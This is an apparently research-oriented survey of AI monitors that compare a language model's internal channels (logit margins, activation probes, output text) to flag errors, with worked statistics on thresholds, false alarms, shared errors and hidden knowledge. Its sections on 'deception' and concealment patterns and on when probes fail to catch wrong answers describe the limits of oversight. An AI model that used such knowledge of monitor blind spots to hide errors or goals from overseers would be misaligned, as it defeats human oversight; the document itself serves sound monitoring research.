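# Disagreement between a model's internal subsystems as a runtime anomaly signal

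## How two parts of a model can disagree, and how an alarm is scored

An AI model often carries the same information in more than one place. A model that captions photographs represents a street scene both in the numbers it computes from the pixels and in the caption it writes. A model that answers questions about a document can draw on the document or on what its weights retain from training. If two such places give different verdicts on the same yes/no question, one of them is wrong. A monitor, a program that runs alongside the model and checks each request, can treat the conflict as a warning sign. A channel is any place from which the monitor can read a verdict, such as the output text, the written reasoning before an answer, or the numbers inside the network.

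The idea predates chatbots. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) describes SelfChecker, a monitor for image classifiers. It relies on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right class in a middle layer but a wrong one by the last layer. At each internal layer, SelfChecker compares the numbers the image produces with those from the training images and finds the most similar class. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers point to a class other than the network's final prediction. Across four image datasets, it raised an alarm on 60.56% of the wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones.

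Those two percentages are not enough to justify relying on such a monitor. A user also needs to know what the disagreement detects (it may be a fault or just a hard input), how often it appears when nothing is wrong, and when it fails to appear even though something is wrong.

### From input to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes them. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them twice. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on each vector separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the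 model converts the last token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Nothing before the sampling step is random. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that activations are therefore a fixed function of the input, so an ideal observer with the full input would gain nothing from them. Real observers are not ideal, so they can still find information in the activations that the model has already worked out but that its answer does not reflect.

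Developers add image input to a language model by putting a second network in front of it. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the usual three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a projector that maps those vectors into the space of the word embeddings, and the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 3. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 squares. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the number to 256, and a linear projection maps each one to the language model's width. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors then enter the context in the same way as other token embeddings. A monitor can therefore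 look for the image's content in the encoder's vectors, in the language model's activations and in the text.

### How a monitor reads a channel

Suppose a user asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. The easiest channel to read is the sampled text. The monitor looks for "yes" or "no", or uses another language model to extract the answer from a longer response. But a single sample doesn't show how probable the answer was. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% will usually print the same word as one that gives it 99%.

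The logit margin, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" just before sampling, recovers the difference. If those are the only two candidates, a margin of 0.2 gives "yes" a probability of 55%, and a margin of 4.6 gives it 99%. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) used the margin on questions with two possible one-token answers to predict whether a hint from the user had changed the model's answer.

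To read the activations, a monitor needs a probe, a small classifier that someone has trained for the purpose. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure at Google DeepMind. They run labelled inputs through the model, save the activations at one middle layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, the score for an input of n tokens is

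score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b ),

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w and b are what the probe has learned, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The method is cheap because the model has computed the activations anyway. Gao measured the extraction of one layer from a 7-billion-parameter model and found an added delay of 0.067% with eight requests in a batch. Google now runs probes of this family in the public Gemini service to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A caution applies to all of them: a probe picks up whatever separates the two groups of training examples, which need not be the property its makers had in mind.

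Attention differs from the other channels in that it shows where information came from but provides no verdict. At each token, every attention head assigns the current and earlier positions weights that add up to one. A monitor can sum the weights on an image or a retrieved document, and check whether an answer supposedly based on the document used it at all. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the weights alone can mislead, because a position with a large weight contributes little if its vector is very short.

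### The disagreement score and its threshold

A disagreement score is a number that states how far two channels differ on one input. If both channels give a probability of "yes", the obvious choice is

d(x) = | a(x) − b(x) |.

Suppose the logit margin puts "yes" at 0.9 for the Danube question and a truth probe on the activations puts it at 0.2. The disagreement score is the difference, 0.7. With yes/no verdicts, the score can only be 0 or 1. For vector channels, such as visual features and a caption embedding, a monitor can use the angle between them. The two channels have to be on a common scale before the monitor compares them, because a probe's 0.9 and a softmax probability of 0.9 may correspond to very different error rates.

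The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, which developers can set without examples of faults. They compute scores on clean inputs and choose a threshold that only a tolerable share of those scores exceeds. If they tolerate 1%, about ten of 1,000 clean requests should score above the threshold. The tolerance is a target for the false alarm rate, the share of good cases on which the alarm sounds. The detection rate is the share of bad cases on which it sounds.

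How many clean cases are enough? If m of them are independent, the monitor can be confident at level 1 − δ that its false alarm rate is below α only if

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Gao calculates that a 5% rate at 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent clean cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate. One of Gao's four experiments, which used an agent that operates a web application, had only 23 such cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor had to abstain.

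This calibration assumes that future clean inputs will resemble those in the calibration set. On AgentDojo, a test in which tool results contain malicious instructions for an agent, Gao's thresholds were set for a 10% false alarm rate but produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that routine model updates also shift the false alarm rate of an unchanged threshold, and that resetting the threshold on clean prompts brings the mean rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

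### The difference from ordinary anomaly detection

Anomaly detection has a long history in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, defines it as treating everything unusual for a given computer or user as suspect, which means comparing new behavior with past behavior. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, apply the approach to a model's activations, with uneven success. They run trusted prompts through the model, record the mean and spread of the activations in each layer, and score a new prompt by how far its activations are from those means, relative to the spread.

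A disagreement monitor compares two channels on the same input, whereas an anomaly detector compares the input with trusted prompts. A question in a rare dialect may be far from every trusted prompt even though the answer and the probe agree, in which case only the anomaly detector fires. If the probe contradicts the answer on an everyday question, only the disagreement monitor fires. Johnston and colleagues encountered a version of the first problem in the dataset they started from. Every prompt that called for normal behaviour contained the name Alice and every prompt that called for faulty behaviour contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. Detection mostly became harder with a larger set of names.

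The border is not perfectly sharp, because SelfChecker uses training images to determine which class each layer points to, and a disagreement monitor needs past data for its probe and its threshold. But a conflict within the model on a single input still triggers the alarm.

### Why a disagreement is informative

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 50 (5%) wrong. A probe on its activations gets 200 (20%) wrong. We assume for now that the probe's errors are independent of the model's.

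On the 50 wrong answers, the probe is right 40 times, and each time it contradicts the answer and triggers the alarm. The other 10 times, the probe is also wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, it agrees with the answer and triggers no alarm. On the 950 right answers, the probe is wrong 190 times, causing 190 false alarms. The channels therefore differ on 230 questions (23%), and only 40 of those 230 alarms (17%) point to a wrong answer.

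The alarm is still informative. Before the comparison, any given answer had a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 17% after a disagreement and falls to about 1.3% (10 in 770) after an agreement. The monitor must not replace the answer with the probe's verdict, because the answer is right in most conflicts.

A probe that is wrong on only 2% of questions exposes 49 of the 50 wrong answers and raises 19 false alarms, so 72% of its alarms are real. The 20% probe does worse, however, if its errors are not independent of the answer's errors. If it is wrong on half of the questions the model answers incorrectly, it exposes only 25 of the 50 wrong answers, and the detection rate drops from 80% to 50%.

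| Probe | Channels differ | Alarms that are real | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Both wrong, no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong on 20%, independent | 23% | 17% | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| Wrong on 2%, independent | 6.8% | 72% | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Wrong on 20%, shares half of the answer's errors | 20% | 12.5% | 50% | 18% | 2.5% |

In the last row, agreement has lost most of its value too. Answers the probe agrees with are wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no monitor.

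### Shared errors

A shared error is a case in which both channels are wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of cases with both wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Chance alone accounts for the product p₁p₂, and correlation accounts for the rest. In the example above, a correlation of only ρ = 0.17 is enough to hide half of the wrong answers.

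The overlap also cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. A probe that is wrong on 2% of questions can share at most 20 of the answer's 50 errors. If it shares all 20, the alarm sounds only on the other 30, so every alarm is real but 40% of the wrong answers go undetected. The absence of false alarms is therefore not evidence that a monitor catches most faults.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same fixed claims, once through their output text and once through probes, and compared the models in pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 for one kind of linear probe and 0.25 for output text. Disagreement within a pair exposed only 39% to 43% of the better probe's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.28, the 20% probe from the worked example would detect 31% of the wrong answers. These results compare different models, and the correlation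 between two channels of one model could be higher or lower. Higher seems the safer guess, since the channels share an input, a training history and most of their computation.

One reason for the overlap is that the same questions tend to be hard for every model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe on a model's own activations predicted whether the model would answer correctly about as well as a probe on a different model's activations. The models succeeded and failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The model's own activations gave an advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions where the models' results differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In contrast, *Activation Monitoring* found no correlation between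 the errors of probes and those of a text classifier, and recommends combining them. But that classifier is a separately trained safety model, so the result is better evidence about adding an outside check than about comparing two readings of one model.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing readers from different model families reduces shared errors, and found only a small benefit. Correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both readers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Improving accuracy helped more. Switching from output text to probes cut shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes made fewer errors.

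An operator cannot count shared errors from the monitor's log, because the log looks the same whether two channels agree on a falsehood or on a truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this part of the error rate cannot be recovered from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions. Asking each question in both directions partly solves the problem. If both readers accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also accept that it is larger, they share an error, because one of those claims is false. After correction for a bias toward "yes", such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in output text, depending on the dataset.

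### Scoring an alarm

Detection rate and false alarm rate belong to one threshold. Lower the threshold and both go up. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

with S⁺ the score of the bad case and S⁻ that of the good one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. In the experiments of Oldfield and colleagues with user hints, the bare logit margin reached between 0.92 and 0.96, and monitors that read the original activations between 0.96 and 0.98.

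A monitor with such a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how common they are. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the bad requests but also flags about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the monitor gives only an alarm or no alarm, its AUROC is 0.945. On a test set that is half bad and half good, as is usual in research, the same monitor would have the same AUROC, but about 99% of its alarms would be real.

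Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and when faults are rare it depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Axelsson's example from intrusion detection has one million log records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. If a detector catches every attack, two thirds of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 0.001%, but only about 2% are real at 0.1%. For the service with 100 bad requests, the false alarm rate would have to be near 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. By Gao's formula, certifying such a threshold requires more than 33,000 independent clean cases.

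Reported false alarm rates are often far higher than that. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that look for faulty tool calls, in which a model invokes an outside program incorrectly. At a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate averaged about 34% for models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion. Faulty tool calls are presumably far more common than one in ten thousand, which improves precision, but a monitor that flags a third of all correct calls is still hard to use.

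A monitor with a high AUROC can also have a detection rate of zero. Suppose 5% of the good cases score above every bad case and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% lies above all the bad cases, so the monitor catches none of them. Gao found a similar result on AgentDojo, where a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts detected none of 38 bad cases at the threshold for 5% false alarms. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, the AUROC was 0.957 and the detection rate was 64%. The threshold there turned out stricter than necessary, with false alarms on only 0.7% of good cases.

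The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A monitor may check an agent many times during a single task, and each check can raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that with a 5% false alarm rate per check and ten independent checks, 40% of harmless tasks set off at least one alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calibrates its thresholds on whole conversations because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless session.

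## When a probe and the model's answer disagree about the truth

The simplest disagreement monitor compares a model's answer to a yes/no question with the output of a truth probe, which is trained to separate true statements from false ones. Most research on this pair examines whether language models encode correct answers that they don't give. For practical purposes, the operator of a monitor needs to know whether the answer is wrong when the two differ, and whether a simpler check would have revealed the error.

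### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are tiny by current standards. They obtained each verdict in two ways. A query reads the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A probe, here a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, estimates whether a given answer to the question is correct. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions based on web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong option) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The probe was more accurate on every dataset with both models. These are the results for GPT-J:

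| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

When there are only two possible answers, a probe that is more accurate than the query raises more real alarms than false ones. On BoolQ and SciQ, false alarms, where the query was right and the probe wrong, were nearly as common as real ones. An alarm that is real slightly more than half the time is still useful on SciQ, where only 16% of all GPT-J's answers are wrong, but much less useful on BoolQ, where 38% are.

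Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each channel was:

- In confabulation, the query is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, each channel does better on a different subset of the questions, so that one is often confident and right where the other is unsure.

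Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. The pattern was also rare, and only CREAK had a significant number of cases. The probe made many errors on CREAK too. Querying the model was no more accurate than chance on that dataset, and they think a better prompt would likely have changed the results.

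Heterogeneity is the reason that combining the channels helps. The combined probability is

p = λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_query,

with the weight λ chosen on 500 validation questions. It beat the probe alone in four of six cases. On SciQ it added 1.9 points for GPT-J, so the probe had missed something that the model's own output contained.

Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. When it gave an answer a probability of 70%, that answer was right about 70% of the time, which was not true of the probabilities obtained by querying the model on BoolQ and CREAK. The comparison was also uneven because the probe, unlike the model, had been trained on labelled questions. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

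### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a much larger gap in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and traced most of it to a single number. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. The test has 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones. Each invalid conclusion differs from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

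Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 18 to separate valid from invalid conclusions in problems with 30 logical structures. They always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.964. When the invalid conclusions were made from the same words as the valid ones, the AUROC was still 0.90.

Some of that signal has little to do with logic. A probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, because a negated conclusion often sounds implausible on its own. The premises mattered most when the edit swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. The AUROC was then 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

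So the activations contain information about validity that the answers do not reflect. Even without a probe or any training, the logit margin between YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model answered YES every time.

Villuri and colleagues express this as an offset. If μ is the average margin over all trials and σ its standard deviation, then

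offset = μ / σ = 4.6.

The model switches to NO only at a margin of zero, which is 4.6 standard deviations below its average margin, and no trial came close to that. Accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies, but AUROC does not reflect the problem because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

The corrected rule moves the cut-off, accepting a conclusion only if the margin exceeds a constant τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one. The fitted value was about 2.93, which means YES must have at least 95% of the two words' combined probability. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

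Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, but changed the ranking of the trials much less. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, which suggests that the extra text did more than improve the cut-off.

To test whether this was specific to one prompt, Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 configurations whose labels had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond an offset of about 2, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margin ranked the trials. The offset also appeared in the 0.6B model before instruction tuning, so the training that makes a model agreeable did not create it.

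A monitor that compares the probe with the answer would have performed well on the 0.6B model by the usual measures. The probe classified 90% of the trials correctly, so the monitor would have flagged most of the 600 wrong answers. But it would have flagged about half of all requests, and every correct flag would have had the same cause. A disagreement rate that high points more to a badly set threshold than to 600 separate faults.

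### Miscalibration, concealment or absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the answer, the margin and the probe together can be used to diagnose the problem. If the margin ranks the cases well, the problem is miscalibration, and a new threshold will fix it without access to the activations. If the probe ranks them well but the margin does not, the problem is what Villuri and colleagues call misalignment or concealment. The model has computed the verdict, but its output does not depend on it in a usable way, so recovering the verdict requires internal access. If neither ranks them well, the verdict is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can find.

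To see whether the diagnosis could come out negative, Villuri and colleagues built a second test, in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Each false claim is the true end point of a different path, so nobody can spot it without following the moves. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is close to absence. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The short paths are the strongest case for concealment in these experiments because the probe's lead is larger there than on the logic problems, but neither channel is accurate enough for an alarm.

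Larger models of the same family left less for a probe to add on the logic problems:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the printed answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The drop in the 8B model's printed answers occurred because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A monitor that reads only the text needs a rule for such responses, whereas one that reads the margin always produces a verdict.

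The 4B model shows how useful a truth probe can be when the model is usually right. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 trials wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63%). The probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies about 60 errors, 30 of them on trials the model also got wrong. The other 30 would be false alarms. A monitor that flags disagreement would therefore raise about 82 alarms, 52 of them for real errors, and would wrongly flag 2.7% of the model's correct answers. This is a respectable result, but the monitor would miss more than a third of the wrong answers because the probe is wrong on them too.

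One failure doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. The model had apparently matched the letters to the wrong verdicts, which shifting the threshold cannot fix.

A probe can be right on many of the questions a model gets wrong even when the output has lost none of the information the probe uses. People often infer such a loss from the probe's success, which overstates the evidence of concealment. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Let the correct class Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the activations contain Z, and let the logits for classes 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always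 outputs class 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the activations is right on every one of those errors, but the output also contains Z, because the second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1.

The fair comparison is between two trained probes, one on the activations and one on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, using prompts that assign tasks to six names and then ask for one name's task. On the 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the probe on the final activations recovered the right task 14% of the time and the probe on the logits 18%. Log loss, a second measure, showed no detectable difference. The test was small, with 20 training examples per possible task, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the activations.

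### When the answer gives itself away

Yes/no questions are especially useful for this kind of research because the answer is a single word, with no other text for a probe to pick up. Longer answers contain more that a probe could pick up. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion, had two other language models grade the results, and trained probes to predict the grades. They then trained a second predictor on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

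The ten features did better than the activations. For the 4B model, they reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, against 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can recognise without looking inside the network. Replacing the graders with a keyword match, a common shortcut, made the probes look about as good as the visible features (0.856 against 0.870). But a keyword match depends on the answer's wording, so a probe can predict the result from the wording alone. Even before the model had begun its answer, four measures of the problem's difficulty beat every probe.

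*PARALLAX* (2026) found a related flaw in standard tests for hallucination (fluent but false text). In four of six widely used datasets, the detectors scored pre-written answers fed to the model instead of its own. This inflated AUROC by up to 0.43, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the evaluation controlled for it. Two trained probes did better, with 0.91 on one dataset, but no method exceeded 0.57 on the hardest one.

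These results matter because a disagreement monitor needs two sources of evidence, and a probe that has learned to recognise short or broken answers adds no evidence beyond the text itself. The monitor will flag answers that look unusual and miss false answers that are well written.

### Detecting a bad input and predicting a bad output

A probe can also detect errors in a model's reasoning almost perfectly and still fail to predict whether the answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 1,400 worked solutions, or traces, from 500 arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. In 900 traces, they replaced one of the model's earlier steps with a wrong one and carried the error through the later steps. The five types of error were a result off by one, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, a number ten times too large, and a percentage subtracted from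 100. They then trained probes to tell corrupted traces from clean ones.

The probes detected errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five setups, which covered four models from the Qwen and Llama families, one of them run both with and without extended reasoning. A probe trained on four types of error also recognised the fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. Measures of uncertainty in the output, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, reached at most 0.69. Without extended reasoning, the models did not hedge once in 258 traces each.

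Goel and colleagues measured general uncertainty and asked the models for confidence scores. They did not test the baseline that did so well for Villuri and colleagues, which asks the model whether an earlier step contained an error and reads the margin between "yes" and "no". The gap between the activations and the output may therefore be smaller than it looks.

The same probes could not predict which corrupted traces would end in a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues counted a failure only if the model solved the clean version of a problem and missed the corrupted one. The probes' AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. There were few failures to predict, because the models solved less than a third of the clean problems in each of the five setups. But if the probes' scores were strongly linked to failure, the link would probably have appeared in at least one of them.

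A corrupted step does not always lead to a wrong answer, because the model may ignore the bad number, recompute it, or not need it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests contain a corrupted step, and that 30 of those go wrong as a result. Suppose also that a probe gives every corrupted request the same high score and every clean request a lower one. If we count only these 30 failures as bad cases, an alarm set at the high score catches all of them, but its other 70 alarms are for requests where the corruption did not make the answer wrong. The probe's AUROC is 0.5 within the corrupted requests, but including the 900 clean ones raises it to 0.96. A single AUROC for clean and corrupted requests together can therefore make a probe that only detects corrupted steps seem to predict wrong answers.

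Goel and colleagues also tried three responses to the alarm:

- Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work.
- Replacing the prior step makes the model write the suspect step again.
- Branch-and-pick samples four versions of the next step and keeps the one that the probe scores as least error-like.

On 65 corrupted traces with Qwen2.5-3B, reprompting changed no outcome. Replacing the prior step turned 21 wrong answers into right ones and 16 right answers into wrong ones. Branch-and-pick corrected 4 answers and made 1 right answer wrong, and with Llama-3.1-8B it corrected 4 and made none wrong. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Branch-and-pick also took about ten times as much compute to run the model.

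In 16 of the 65 traces, about a quarter, the model had reached a correct answer despite the corrupted step, and rewriting the step made the answer wrong. The probe had correctly detected the corruption in these traces, but the response to it did harm. Rewriting also cut the share of traces on which the probe fired from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, with no matching gain in accuracy, so a falling alarm rate after an intervention is poor evidence that the answers have improved. The effect varied by type of error. Rewriting corrected 7 answers and broke 1 when the unit was wrong, but corrected 2 and broke 4 when the percentage was wrong.

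Other probes do predict failure. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the last token of a programming task, before the model wrote any code, to predict whether the code would pass its tests. Longer prompts were harder, so the analysis removed the part of the activations that prompt length explains, and a signal remained. But length is only one aspect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included question difficulty in the baseline and found that activations from early in the reasoning then added little to predictions across different questions, though they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

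Goel and colleagues removed most of the effect of difficulty by comparing each corrupted problem with its own clean version, which may explain why their probes found nothing. A difficulty detector is still useful to an operator, who can use it to send hard questions to a better model. But it gives the same warning for right and wrong answers to a hard question, so it doesn't serve the purpose of a disagreement alarm.

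### Do models know more than they say?

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) popularized the idea that a language model contains more information than it expresses. It reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. Villuri and colleagues accept this observation but conclude that most of the gap is miscalibration. Whether their conclusion extends beyond the logic problems they used depends on what one compares the activations with.

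*Revealing economic facts* (2025), for example, found that a linear model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the model's text output did, in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The text output was a printed number, which leaves out the other information in the model's output probabilities, so the result is compatible with either view.

The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, because their definition does not involve a threshold. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, score every answer, and compute

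K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's activations gives a higher K than any score based on its token probabilities. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the difference between the scores in any pair, so an offset of the kind Villuri and colleagues found cannot produce a gap in K.

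One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidates were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put BMW first and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was true ordered five correctly. A probe on the model's activations ordered all eight correctly.

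Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe had the highest K every time, beating the best output score by an average of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

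A new threshold would not remove these differences in ranking, but the differences do not directly make a good alarm. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the best answer a score of only 0.465, so a monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected the right answers along with the wrong ones. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but choosing by plain probability already reached 22.3%. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, while the output scores required no training.

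Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, removed that last inequality. They trained a predictor on everything available without internal access, including the prompt, the response, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples, then measured how much adding the activations improved it. In one task, models recalled the identifiers of known security weaknesses and attack techniques, and the predictor had to detect invented ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor using only the activations had an AUROC of 0.944. The predictor without them reached 0.989, and adding them raised that by only 0.002. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where the output was less informative, the gain was 0.03 to 0.04 for both models they tested.

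How one asks the question matters as much. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with two kinds of output in 12 models on three tests of general knowledge. When the model chose among lettered options, its output beat the activations in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3 to 26 points. With cloze scoring, which measures how probable the text of each answer is as a continuation of the question, the activations beat the output in 34 of the 36. A researcher who used only cloze scoring would have reported hidden knowledge in almost every case.

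The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the activations outperformed the output in 11 of 12 models, by as much as 41 points. Most of that advantage remained when Armstrong and colleagues derived the signal from the answers alone, so it probably reflects whether a statement looks true on its own. The advantage disappeared in one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-14B.

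On balance, the calibration reading explains most of the gap on questions with a fixed set of answers, and it explains more as models grow. For models that do the task well, the probe's remaining advantage on these questions is at most a few hundredths of AUROC. The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger for obscure facts that a model has to produce from memory, but it comes from small models and untrained output scores. None of these models was trained to conceal anything, so the results provide little evidence about a model that falsely denies a hidden goal. For ordinary errors, an operator who can read the logits should start with the margin and a fitted threshold, and add a probe only if it catches errors that the margin misses.

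Neither the probe nor the model's answer can reveal a truth that the model never learned. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that refusing to answer is the model's own decision, so the activations must contain it, whereas correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, which the model need not represent. In its experiments, activations predicted correctness better than simple features of the prompt did, but by at most about three points.

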